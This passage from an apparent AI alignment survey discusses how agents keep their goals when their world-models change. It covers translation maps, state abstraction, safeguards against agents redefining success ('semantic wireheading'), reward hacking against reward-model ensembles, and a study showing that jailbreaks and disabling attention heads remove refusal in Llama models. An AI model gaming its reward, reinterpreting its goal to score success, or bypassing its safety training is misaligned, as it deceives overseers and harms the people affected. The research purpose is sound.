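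De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which scores 1, while every other place scores 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

A simple search program started from random maps and kept making small changes that improved the match. The table shows the best map from ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the second place from the left, to show what the map does away from the ends.

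| Place in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, the new middle place gets half the full value because it corresponds about equally well to two old places.

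The ends of the corridor translate well because the agent can see when it has reached one, but the middle is harder to translate. One step right from the middle of the new corridor always leads to the fourth place. But if the agent predicts this step by translating into the old ontology and back, de Blanc's maps give the fourth place a probability of only 36 per cent and the right-hand end about 50 per cent.

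Such errors could build up over many translations. Suppose the agent kept switching between believing the corridor had four places and believing it had five, and translated its goal each time. A goal of standing at the right end would never change. But if the goal were to stand in the second place, then after translating the goal back and forth five times, that place would be worth only 0.57, and the third place, which began at zero, would be worth 0.40.

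De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he wants to start discussion of the problem rather than settle it. The method needs too much computation for large ontologies. It assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions, that time passes in equal steps in both ontologies, and that each ontology has a finite number of discrete states. It therefore can't yet help the heating agent, which has to deal with continuous physics. The search also settled on different maps in different runs, so an agent that stopped searching too early might end up with a different goal.

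Another weakness is that the formula doesn't include U. It favours the map that best preserves predictions, but a difference that matters a lot to the goal may have little effect on predictions. For example, a room of happy people and a room of people pretending to be happy might look and sound almost the same. A map that mixed up the two would score only slightly worse, even if the agent's whole goal was to make people happy.

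### Goals that need no translation

An agent's observations keep the same form when its theories change, so designers could avoid translating the goal by defining it over observations alone. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, has a goal of this kind: it tries to maximise the numbers it receives through its reward channel. Everitt and colleagues' model of self-modification also scores histories of actions and percepts, so its agents never face an ontological crisis.

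De Blanc rejects this approach because designers usually care about what the agent does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification* gives the example of an agent that is supposed to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. If its goal is to receive pictures of diamonds, it can build a device that takes over its webcam and shows it pictures. The goal stays stable, but the agent can achieve it without making the diamond its designers wanted.

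Designers could instead state the goal in physical terms and never allow those terms to change. Diamond seems suitable because it can be defined crisply as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky imagines designers who know about atoms but not about nuclear physics. They build an agent, AIXI-atomic, that can consider only worlds of classical atoms, and tell it to maximise the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

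AIXI-atomic can't have an ontological crisis, since it can't represent a world without basic atoms. But it still has to explain the results of quantum experiments. The simplest explanation open to it is that somewhere in a universe of classical atoms, an enormous computer simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. Its behavior would be hard to predict, but it would not value the diamonds we know, which contain nuclei and electrons.

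A goal tied to fixed physical terms may refer to nothing in the real world. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) similarly argues that some utility functions don't correspond coherently to anything in the physics of our universe, so an agent with such a function can't achieve its aims. Designers today could define diamond in terms of quantum fields, but Yudkowsky points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century. He also expects the problem to appear long before an agent discovers new physics, because the agent will probably first find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

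### Pointing at a concept

A more flexible plan is to let the agent learn its own concept of diamond and attach the goal to it. After each change of ontology, the agent has to find the concept again. Yudkowsky suggests two ways. A program could search the agent's model for something that fits a description, such as clusters of six smaller things of one kind and six of another, each linked to four similar clusters in a tetrahedral pattern. Or it could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds.

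Both searches need a model in which a program can recognise objects and causes. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its observations, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in such a program. Designers would have to restrict the form in which the agent represents the world. Yudkowsky thinks they could do this without limiting which observations the agent can predict. But nobody has shown how to do it for an agent that switches between several levels of description, as people do when they think about wings in aerodynamics and atoms in chemistry.

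When the search gives an ambiguous result, the agent could ask its programmers, but only if it can still identify them. If its instructions define a programmer as something made of carbon atoms, and its new model of the world contains only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask.

The task becomes harder when the goal is to satisfy another person's values. Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, points out that people mostly care about latent variables, the things in their model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly. For example, people want strangers they will never meet to actually be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing it.

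Suppose an AI tries to learn these values by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking which they prefer. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so people don't mark it down. They do mark down worlds in which news reports show mass graves. The AI may conclude that people object to the reports and would prefer genocides to be hidden from them.

An AI that tried to satisfy the person's values directly would still have to know which things in the world correspond to the variables in the person's head. Sometimes nothing corresponds to them. For example, a person might care about the happiness of ghosts, not just about believing that they are happy. If the AI uses the person's model of the world, it will plan for ghosts and make bad predictions, but in its own, better model, the happiness of ghosts is undefined. Wentworth calls the task of finding this correspondence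 the pointers problem, and considers it the main conceptual barrier to AI alignment.

There is some hope of solving the problem, because many human concepts match patterns in the world. An alien with very different ideas could still notice that trees have a lot in common, and that examining one tree helps predict others. There may also be ways to use a person's model only where it is needed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modeling what a human evaluator believes an AI has done and interpreting the evaluator's feedback in light of those beliefs. They also consider when a translation between the AI's features and the evaluator's would let the AI's model be used in place of the evaluator's.

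One commenter on Wentworth's post doubts that a general rule for matching models could be enough. People have often learned that something they valued doesn't exist and had to decide what to value instead. How to make that decision also depends on their preferences, so the commenter thinks an AI should learn how people would want it to handle such cases.

### Keeping the value of something that turned out to be different

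Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, also by Yudkowsky, argues that if something valuable turns out to consist of smaller parts, one should by default value the parts in that arrangement as much as one valued the whole. On this view, the heating agent shouldn't conclude that temperature was an illusion and that it has nothing left to want. Hot water was still hot after scientists discovered that heat is the disordered motion of particles, so someone who wanted the world to be warm can go on wanting it.

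The default doesn't settle every case. Someone who values warmth might count both fireplaces and chilli peppers as warm. After learning that the two have little in common physically, they could keep valuing both or decide that only fireplaces ever mattered. The diamond maximiser faces the same difficulty when it discovers neutrons and must decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. Yudkowsky compares this with asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities of people but not others. Any rule that translates "person" into a list of mental abilities will determine how much chimpanzees count, even if its designers never thought about them.

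An agent also can't tell from consistency alone whether it should keep a value. Yudkowsky compares an agent that has erased all its concern for warmth with one that now cares about the motion of particles. Both are consistent, and neither wants to become the other. A confused agent that hasn't yet decided could become either. He prefers the second outcome, but he presents this as an appeal to intuitions people already have, not as a consequence of the physics.

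### The claim that fixed goals are unstable

In *Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation* (2025), David McFadzean argues that better translation methods alone would not solve the problem. He self-published the paper on the website of his project, Axionic Agency, and lists ChatGPT 5.2, an OpenAI language model, as co-author. He gives the proofs only in outline, in a few lines each.

He starts by separating a goal from the words or code that express it. A goal expression, G, is a finite string of symbols. By itself it doesn't assign a value to anything. It does so only through an interpretation, I(G, M_w, M_s), which depends on the agent's model of the world, M_w, and its model of itself, M_s. The argument then goes as follows:

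1. Two world-models can make equally good predictions while dividing the world into different objects and causes.
2. G mentions only a finite number of things, and different models can attach its terms to different parts of the world. So for any goal that isn't trivial, there are two acceptable models under which G gives different values.
3. An agent that learns moves from one model to another. Its predictions may converge while its interpretation of G never does.
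4. Therefore no combination of intelligence, accuracy, reflection and learning "suffices to guarantee the existence of a fixed terminal goal".

A companion post, *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025), gives the example of somebody in 1950 who wants to cure cancer, which people then thought of as one disease. Researchers later found that it is hundreds of diseases, and the original goal doesn't specify which ones to cure.

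McFadzean concludes that any attempt to preserve a fixed goal will end up freezing the agent's learning, privileging one interpretation of the goal, or inducing "representational degeneracy". He doesn't define the last phrase. The project's glossary, Axionic Agency's *Key Concepts*, describes a "trivial" condition in which every possible outcome satisfies the goal, and he probably means something like this.

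### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is weaker than the conclusion McFadzean draws from it. It shows that competence alone doesn't guarantee a stable goal, but many goals could still be stable. Yet the companion post states that goals "cannot be" stable. The proof doesn't support this, because its second step shows that the goal would differ between some pair of models, but not that a learning agent will ever move from one to the other. De Blanc's agent changed its ontology and still wanted to stand at the right end of the corridor. McFadzean himself accepts that a goal such as producing an exact pattern of bits is stable, although he considers it trivial.

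The proof also treats any change in the numbers as a change in the goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, explain why this is too strict. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two utility functions have the same meaning if they express the same preferences. Suppose the heating agent scores a cool room at 10 and a warm one at 20, and after a change of ontology scores them at 50 and 68. If it has converted every score with the formula that turns Celsius into Fahrenheit, it will make the same choices as before. Its scores could switch between the two scales forever, and so never converge, without any change in its preferences.

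McFadzean could repair this by restating the proof in terms of preferences. His cancer example suggests that new knowledge can leave preferences unsettled too, since someone has to decide which cancers to treat first. But most of the original goal survives. A doctor from 1950 would surely have regarded a cure for leukaemia as progress, and would not have said that discovering many cancers had made the goal meaningless. A commenter on *A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis*, which makes a similar argument, suggests that greater knowledge might change how a final goal relates to an agent's other concepts without changing what the goal means.

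McFadzean also argues that a capable agent will exploit its freedom to reinterpret the goal by choosing representations that raise its score without improving anything in the world. This is true of an agent that judges a new interpretation by the score it would get after adopting it, as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent does, but an agent that judges the new interpretation by its present one has no motive to do this. It loses this protection only when its present interpretation no longer applies to the world as it now understands it. The agent then needs a rule for translating the goal.

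### Whether a translation map escapes the three options

De Blanc's agent keeps learning, so its designers haven't frozen it, and its goal hasn't become trivial, since only one of the five places satisfies it. The remaining possibility is that the agent relies on privileged semantics, and it does in McFadzean's broad sense, which includes any privileged ontology, any outside anchor for what words refer to, and any assumption that something must stay the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc's programmers choose the first ontology and assume that the goal now refers to the new state with the most similar role.

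A translation map therefore still falls under one of the three options, privileged semantics. AIXI-atomic also relies on privileged semantics, but it behaves very differently from the corridor agent. AIXI-atomic can only describe the world in terms of classical atoms, so its model fails to match the real world, whereas the corridor agent can adopt a better ontology and still pursue its goal. McFadzean's classification puts a rigid vocabulary and a flexible translation rule in the same category, although only the rigid vocabulary does this damage.

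McFadzean's own solution, in *The Interpretation Operator* (2025), is also a translation map. An agent may carry a goal into a new ontology only if the map preserves what he calls goal-relevant structure, which is the way the goal groups together all possible states that are equally good. The agent also may not adopt an interpretation that makes its predictions worse, which should stop it from choosing one merely because it is convenient.

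McFadzean compares these requirements to the conservation laws of physics, because they limit how an interpretation may change without specifying an outcome to aim for. But they do seem to specify one. To check whether a map preserves the groups, the agent has to know which differences matter to the goal. If it always preserves those groups and their order, it keeps the same preferences between them, which is what most people would mean by a fixed goal.

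The requirements may also permit gradual change, because the agent compares each interpretation only with the one immediately before it. McFadzean intends this to prevent sudden jumps in meaning, and he allows only approximations that preserve the important distinctions. But an agent that made a small mistake in each comparison would not detect the total error, because it never checks against the original interpretation. In de Blanc's corridor, a single round trip lowers the value of the second place from 1 to 0.85, which might look tolerable each time it happened.

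### Choosing what the goal is about

*Ontological Refinement and Semantic Transport* (McFadzean, 2025) excludes privileged semantics, including basic terms whose meaning somebody simply asserts. It also counts human values as a privileged anchor, which may enter only at a later stage of the theory. Its rules accept good and bad values equally.

But somebody has to decide what a goal is about, because the evidence doesn't determine it. The heating agent can learn from observations how particles will move when it switches on a heater, but not that its designers cared about warmth rather than, say, the glow of the heater's light. Yudkowsky's two consistent agents agree about all the physics and differ only in whether they still value heat.

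A question in the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the same difficulty. Suppose a system learns to translate between ontologies from people's answers to purely objective questions. If good translation requires an understanding of human values, where did the system get that understanding? One reply is based on the assumption that there is a true boundary for the system to find. If that is right, the designers supplied part of the answer by making that assumption.

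So privileged semantics seems to be an ordinary part of specifying a goal. McFadzean's theorem is useful as a warning that designers can't leave this part to the agent's intelligence. They have to choose a translation rule before they know what the agent will discover, and they may choose badly. An agent that protects its goal would then have a reason to protect the bad rule too.

McFadzean proposes that when a goal has no acceptable translation, the agent should stop acting on it. The agent can keep learning and can act on any other goals that still make sense, but it must not guess what the untranslated goal means. It can resume if it later finds an acceptable translation, but it may never find one. This is safer than letting the agent pick whatever meaning suits it, but stopping can also cause harm. If an ontological crisis in January makes the heating agent shut down until it works out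 what "temperature" refers to, the pipes will freeze.

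## Ignoring distinctions the goal did not draw

The heating agent could avoid shutting down if it learned to describe the world in new terms but kept scoring it in the old ones. This is easiest when learning only splits an old state into finer ones. Suppose the agent describes rooms as warm or cold, then learns to tell damp warm rooms from dry warm ones. If it gives both the score it used to give any warm room, nothing it learns about dampness can change its goal.

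Coarse-graining means treating several distinguishable states as one. An agent that protects its goal this way scores each new state with U∘φ, as de Blanc's corridor agent did. It doesn't have to search for the best φ, because each fine state corresponds to the coarse state it came from. The agent can also keep learning, because it plans with the detailed model and ignores the detail only when it scores the results.

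### Two kinds of recovery

Suppose designers build a medical agent whose goal gives 1 to a patient who recovers and 0 to one who doesn't, and subtracts a small amount for the cost of treatment. The agent later learns that "recovered" covers both full recovery and recovery with a lasting disability. The old goal gives both 1. The designers would give the first 1 and the second 0.2, but they never wrote this down because their categories didn't separate the two.

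The agent has two treatments to choose from, and both always save the patient:

| Treatment | Cost | Result | Agent's score | Designers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.03 | Full recovery | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Short | 0.01 | Lasting disability | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The agent picks the short treatment even though it correctly predicts the disability. By the designers' standard, it gives up 0.8 of the value of the patient's recovery to save 0.02. A doctor who didn't know about the disability might have made the same choice, but would have stopped on finding out. As the agent's model improves, it will probably find more savings like this that sacrifice other things the goal doesn't mention.

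### When merging states does no harm

Many distinctions don't matter. If the agent learns to tell patients in blue gowns from patients in green ones, it can safely score them alike. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "state abstraction" for treating different states as the same. They have worked out when this is safe, although they wanted to make planning manageable rather than to protect goals. When a robot arranges objects, for example, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of objects, so it helps to group some states together.

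They usually assume that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows some policy. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted earlier methods into five kinds, according to what two states must have in common before the agent may merge them. The same researchers summarise the results in a later paper (Walsh, Li and Littman, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*):

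| What the merged states share | Does planning find the best policy? | Does Q-learning find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward for each action and the chances of what follows | Yes | Yes |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, although its estimates may never settle |
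| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The results for Q-learning assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and makes its updates smaller over time. In the fourth row, the merged states can differ in the value of their inferior actions. The estimate for such an action then depends on which of those states the agent has been visiting, which changes with its behaviour. The estimates settle if the agent follows a fixed policy while it learns. Whether or not they settle, the action with the highest estimate is the best one.

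The medical example shows why the last row fails. Once a patient has recovered, with or without a disability, the best next step is to send them home. The two conditions share a best action, but the designers value recovery at 1 without a disability and 0.2 with one. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) defines a merged state's reward as a weighted average of the rewards of the states in it. With equal weights, the merged condition's reward is 0.6. So even if the designers supplied the right scores, an agent that merged the two conditions in its model would expect 0.6 from either treatment and choose the cheaper one.

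However, the merger can meet the strictest requirement in the table, because the two merged conditions earn the same reward under the agent's own goal and lead to the same next step. These guarantees all take the reward as given. They establish that the agent loses nothing by the standard of its present goal, which does not help designers who left something out of that goal.

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) points out that states with the same rewards and consequences can still have different values if the policy acts on the ignored distinction. This corrects one of the original results, in which Li and colleagues concluded that such states must have the same value under every policy. For example, two wards might differ only in the colour of their walls. If the agent treats patients only in the blue ward, the wards will have very different values. The best policy does not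 need to use the distinction, so the guarantees about finding that policy still hold. But an agent that ignores a distinction when it scores outcomes should also ignore it when it acts.

Exact matches are rare in practice. Abel and colleagues therefore allow an agent to merge states whose values are merely close. If the optimal values of each action differ by at most ε, the policy that is best for the merged states loses at most

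2ε/(1 − γ)²

when the agent uses it in the real world. With γ = 0.9, that is 200ε. The highest possible total is 10, so the bound is useless once ε reaches 0.05. The two kinds of recovery differ by 0.8. If the agent instead compares rewards and the chances of what follows, the bound is looser still. In a world of 100 states, ε would have to be below about 0.00006 before the bound ruled anything out.

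Merging can also disrupt learning. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard algorithm R-Max can make an unlimited number of mistakes even when the merger itself would do little harm.

### Concepts made for one goal

An agent is fairly easy to correct if it keeps a detailed model and ignores the detail only when scoring. When the designers notice the problem with disabilities, they can, if the agent lets them, change one score from 1 to 0.2, and the agent will switch to the long treatment at once. The agent can't switch if it has also merged the two conditions in its model, because the new score would apply to a state it can no longer recognise.

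An agent that can modify itself may well merge states that its present goal treats alike, to save memory and computation. Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues warn in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (2020) that abstraction always discards information and may leave an agent unable even to represent a good policy.

Walsh and colleagues show how much information an agent can drop in a small grid world. Besides its position, the agent has a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. It can raise either, but doing so doesn't help it reach its goal. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, while the penalty for raising the colour grows as the colour goes up. With d = 100, there are 10,000 combinations of colour and counter at every position. An agent that preserves the value of every action can drop the counter but must keep the colour, which leaves 100. If it preserves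 only the best action and its value, it can drop both and keep only its position. If it preserves only the best action, it also drops one of its two position coordinates, and planning then produces a bad policy.

Concepts fitted closely to one goal are less likely to suit another. The agent that keeps only its position has the smallest model that still guarantees the best policy. If its designers now want it to finish with the colour set to 5, it has no concept of colour left and must learn one from new experience. The agent that dropped only the counter still has that concept, so it could start planning immediately.

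Designers can prepare for this by choosing concepts that serve many goals. Walsh and colleagues solve a sample of related tasks and keep every variable that matters in at least one of them. They acknowledge that this may leave out something essential if the sample is small or the new task is unusual. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee that covers a distribution of tasks, but somebody has to specify the distribution. The medical agent's designers would have to anticipate that disability might matter later, and if they had, they would probably have put it in the goal.

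### Success by redescription

So far the agent has merged different kinds of success, but the worst case is when it merges success with failure. Suppose the medical agent spends most of its time predicting how many beds will be free. A patient who has recovered and a patient who has died both leave an empty bed, so the agent can treat them as one state, "discharged", and predict free beds just as well. If it then scores that state as it used to score "recovered", it will count every death as a success.

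The chess program had to edit its utility function to set its utility to 1, but here the function is unchanged and still assigns 1 to recovery. Only the map from new states to old ones is wrong. In the Axionic Agency glossary, McFadzean calls meeting a goal by reinterpretation alone "semantic wireheading". A hedonistic agent might do this on purpose, but the hospital example suggests that it could also happen through ordinary compression, without any motive.

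The two safeguards McFadzean proposes apply to goals that are either met or not met, because he treats a goal as a set of rules and counts a situation as a success if it breaks none of them. They would need to be extended to cover partial scores such as 0.2.

The first safeguard forbids new interpretive freedom. A goal's rules assign roles, such as patient and surgeon, and sometimes two roles are interchangeable. If the rules require two nurses on a shift and treat them alike, swapping them makes no difference to which rules are broken. McFadzean (2025), in *Making Refinement Symmetry Precise and Testable*, requires that learning add no swaps of this kind except trivial ones:

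Gauge(C′)/Red(C′) ≅ Φ(Gauge(C)).

C and C′ are the rules before and after learning. Gauge(C) is the set of swaps that make no difference under C, Red(C′) contains the swaps that affect only redundant detail, and Φ translates the old swaps into the new description. For instance, the agent may keep two copies of a concept, as long as both must obey the rules.

The second safeguard, in McFadzean (2025), *Blocking Semantic Wireheading as a Structural Impossibility*, forbids any growth in what counts as success:

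S′ ⊆ R(S).

S and S′ are the sets of successful situations before and after the change, and R maps each old situation to its new description. Every situation in S′ must be the new description of some situation in S. The agent may come to regard an old success as a failure, but not the reverse.

### Why McFadzean wants both

*No-Go Results for Goal-Based and Weak-Invariant Alignment* (McFadzean, 2025) gives a counterexample to using either safeguard alone. The agent defeats the first by adding an irrelevant condition to a rule. Suppose the rule is "if a patient is in danger, call a doctor". The agent invents a label, "flagged", which predicts nothing about the patient, changes the rule to "if a patient is in danger and flagged, call a doctor", and then flags nobody. The rules still connect the same roles in the same way, so McFadzean concludes that the first safeguard detects nothing. The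 second safeguard detects the change, because leaving a patient in danger without a doctor used to count as a failure and now counts as a success.

The second safeguard also blocks a more unusual way around a rule. An agent with a rule against harming patients might come to see itself as spread across all the hospital's computers, so that hardly any harmful act is clearly its own. More situations would then satisfy the rule, even though nothing in the hospital had changed.

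The agent can defeat the second safeguard by making two roles interchangeable without changing which situations succeed. McFadzean states this case abstractly, but consent forms provide an example. Suppose one rule requires the surgeon to sign, and another requires the patient to sign if the surgeon has. Both rules hold only when both people have signed. The agent replaces the second rule with "the patient must sign". The same situations succeed, so the second safeguard permits the change. The first safeguard rejects it because the surgeon and the patient had different roles in the original rules but can be swapped in the new ones.

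This counterexample is less worrying than the first. An agent that cares only about success would behave as before, and most people would consider the new pair of rules a harmless simplification. The change could matter if the agent had to choose between failures, or if a later revision relied on the two roles being interchangeable. McFadzean hasn't shown that either would cause harm, so his case for the first safeguard is weaker than his case for the second.

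It also isn't clear that the first safeguard misses the flagging trick. An earlier version, in McFadzean's *Semantic Gauge Symmetry Under Ontological Enrichment* (2025), includes a clause under which an old situation counts as a success after learning if and only if it did before. That clause would block the trick on its own. For a goal that is simply met or not met, it amounts to coarse-graining, since every old situation must keep its original classification. It would also stop the designers from reclassifying a disability as a failure if the old model had already described that disability separately.

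### The merger that slips through

The second safeguard has a gap. When the medical agent merges recovered and dead patients into "discharged", the new state descends from an old success because it includes recovered patients. It may therefore count as a success under S′ ⊆ R(S), even for patients who died.

McFadzean gives a second formula, R⁻¹(S′) ⊆ S, which he describes as equivalent. It requires every old situation that leads to a new success to have been a success itself. This does block the merger, since the dead patients were failures. But it allows a new situation that no old situation leads to to count as a success, which the first formula forbids. To block both, designers would have to adopt both formulas.

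McFadzean (2025), in *Trying to Break RSI and ATI on Purpose*, recognises that an agent could cheat by merging situations, and relies on a more basic rule to prevent this, which is that the agent must still be able to express every distinction it could express before. The rule would keep recovery and death distinct, but it would also prevent the agent from saving memory by merging states, even when the merger is harmless. It may also have a loophole, because the same set of requirements lets an agent abandon an old concept if it can explain why it once relied on the concept and why the concept now fails.

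Splitting a state causes a different problem. McFadzean defines R so that it maps each old situation to just one new situation. If R maps "recovered" to "full recovery", then no old situation maps to "recovery with lasting disability", and that outcome can't count as a success. The agent would then no longer choose the short treatment, which would please the designers. But R could equally map "recovered" to "recovery with lasting disability", and then full recovery wouldn't count. The safeguard doesn't determine which of the two the agent should choose.

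### Discoveries that look like cheating

A rule that prevents success from growing may also block real progress. Whether it does depends on what the agent has discovered.

Suppose researchers develop a drug that cures more patients. If a situation is just the patient's final condition, the safeguard permits the drug, because it is a new way to reach an outcome that already counted as success. But McFadzean also allows a situation to be a whole history of events. A history that includes the new drug may have no ancestor in the old model, and then the cure wouldn't count as success.

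New kinds of outcome pose a worse problem. If a patient lives well with an artificial organ that the old model could not describe, the designers would surely call this a success, but by default the agent can't. McFadzean intends this caution, because an agent that could count new situations as successes might create them just to count them.

The agent might also discover that some apparent failures were successes. For example, it may have classed patients as still infected because a test kept finding traces of a virus, then learn that the traces are harmless fragments and the patients had recovered weeks earlier. Both of McFadzean's formulas forbid reclassifying these patients, so the agent would go on treating healthy people.

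McFadzean doesn't seem to want this result. *What It Means for Meaning to Survive Refinement* (McFadzean, 2025) allows an agent to make its goal easier to satisfy if its model has genuinely improved, but not by reinterpretation alone. The discovery about viral fragments would count as an improvement because it helps predict who can infect others. But the formulas for the second safeguard don't include this exception. Adding it would let an agent attach a convenient reinterpretation to an unrelated discovery, for example by learning something true about viruses and redefining "recovered" in the same revision.

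To prevent that, the designers would need to tell which part of a revision reflects new knowledge and which part only changes the goal's meaning. McFadzean (2025), in *What Could Survive Ontological Refinement Without Privilege*, lists this as the main threat to the second safeguard, because a purely semantic change may be impossible to define formally.

Without an exception, the set of successes can only stay the same or shrink. If each revision of the model made the agent doubt 2 per cent of the successes it still recognised, about 36 per cent of the original ones would remain after 50 revisions. The obvious remedy is to let doctors approve new kinds of success as they arise. McFadzean's theory excludes this remedy because it allows no mechanism that asks a user or defers to an outside authority, but a hospital would have no reason to accept that restriction.

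## Storing the goal in many places

The medical agent stores its goal in one place, a single definition of "recovered", so one bad revision can ruin it. Redundancy means storing the same goal in several places or forms, so that the agent can lose one and still have the goal. It is meant to let the goal survive harmful changes, which the methods described so far mostly try to prevent.

### Copies and votes

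In the simplest scheme, the agent keeps three identical copies of its utility function and scores each outcome by majority vote. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of failing, whatever happens to the others. The vote fails only if at least two copies do, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

Three copies are therefore about 30 times as reliable as one. With five copies, the chance of failure falls to about 0.00001.

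These figures assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a 0.001 chance that a single fault, such as a bug in the program that writes the copies, damages all of them. The total chance of failure is then about 0.0013 with three copies and 0.0010 with five, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.001.

Identical copies protect a goal against a failing disk or a copying error, but not against a deliberate change, since an agent that decides to adopt a new goal can edit all three. They also don't help when the meaning of the goal shifts. If the medical agent starts to count both recovered and dead patients as "discharged", it will reinterpret every copy the same way.

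Different formulations of the goal may do better. The designers could give the agent a written definition of "recovered", a thousand past cases that doctors have classified, and a questionnaire for patients to fill in a month after treatment. If the agent comes to count deaths as recoveries under the written definition, the doctors' labels will contradict it, and no questionnaires will come back from the dead patients. The disagreement warns the designers that something has changed. (This variety is unrelated to McFadzean's "representational degeneracy".)

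All three formulations depend on the agent's world-model for their input, as the frozen danger-rating module did. If the world-model no longer distinguishes dead patients from living ones, the agent can't look up the right past cases either. The designers may also have overlooked the same thing in every formulation. If none of the thousand patients had a lasting disability and the questionnaire doesn't ask about it, all three formulations have the same gap.

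### Judges that share their mistakes

Developers of language models already use several imperfect accounts of what people want. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score another model's answers. Its role in training is similar to that of an agent's terminal goal, though it isn't one. A language model trained to get high scores from it may learn to exploit its mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Averaging several reward models should make reward hacking harder if they make different mistakes.

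Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, than when they differed only in the final stage. Even then, the language model learned some behaviors that every member wrongly scored highly.

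Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of extra judges. Suppose J judges have errors of equal variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between them. The error in their average score has variance

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

which makes the panel worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6, and even a thousand are worth less than 2.

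In a test with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because Afrin and Shihab had to measure errors against another learned judge, and random noise in that judge looks exactly like an error the whole panel shares.

Comparing the judges' scores can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates long answers by 0.2, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were better by 0.2, so telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence. Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between judges, which averaging already reduces.

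Shared errors do more harm as the search for high scores gets harder. If a language model writes K answers and the panel picks the one it likes best, the panel may overrate that answer, apart from any constant bias, by an average of up to

√(2v log K),

where v is the variance of the panel's error, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. Take σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. For the best of 32 answers, this limit is 2.6 with one judge and 2.1 with four. With four judges and a thousand answers, it is 2.9. The extra search has cancelled the benefit of the three extra judges, at least in this worst case.

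Afrin and Shihab also tested panels on school maths problems, whose answers they could check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. The full panel of five judges picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, and overrated its picks less. But it picked a correct answer for only 10 per cent of the problems, although 37 per cent had at least one correct answer among the 32. None of the cleverer ways of combining the judges' scores clearly beat a plain average.

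If the reward models share a bias, adding more of them makes the result more predictable but does not remove the bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the trained model then converges on the behaviour that best fits the biased average. An agent that planned using several formulations of its goal would have the same problem, because a thorough search for high-scoring outcomes would tend to find those that every formulation overrates.

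### Spreading refusal through a network

Redundancy can also mean spreading one behaviour across many parts of a single network. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how many attention heads language models rely on to refuse harmful requests. An attention head is a small component that gathers information from other parts of the text, and most of the models they tested have 1,024.

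They calculated a "refusal direction" by taking the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. They then ranked the attention heads by how strongly each one's output pointed along that direction, and switched off the highest-ranking ones. Llama-3 normally refused to explain how to poison someone's food, but with 50 heads off, about 5 per cent of the total, it gave step-by-step instructions. In Llama-2, several heads ranked near the top for all 50 harmful prompts.

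Jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, seem to exploit this concentration. They reduced the combined contribution of the eight most important heads without anyone modifying the network.

To spread the behaviour out, Huang and colleagues trained each model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off half the heads in every layer. This forced the model to learn to refuse without relying on any particular head. They also trained it on its usual answers to harmless instructions, with every head working, to preserve its other abilities. The table gives percentages before and after this training, and its second column shows the range over four kinds of jailbreak.

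| Model | Harmful answers under attack | Score on a general knowledge test | Innocent but suspicious-looking requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38–100 → 0–0.7 | 46.4 → 45.6 | 79.1 → 81.1 |
| Llama-3 | 74–100 → 0–1.3 | 65.0 → 63.8 | 62.6 → 60.2 |
| Qwen | 81–100 → 0–2 | 54.2 → 53.2 | 54.3 → 54.2 |
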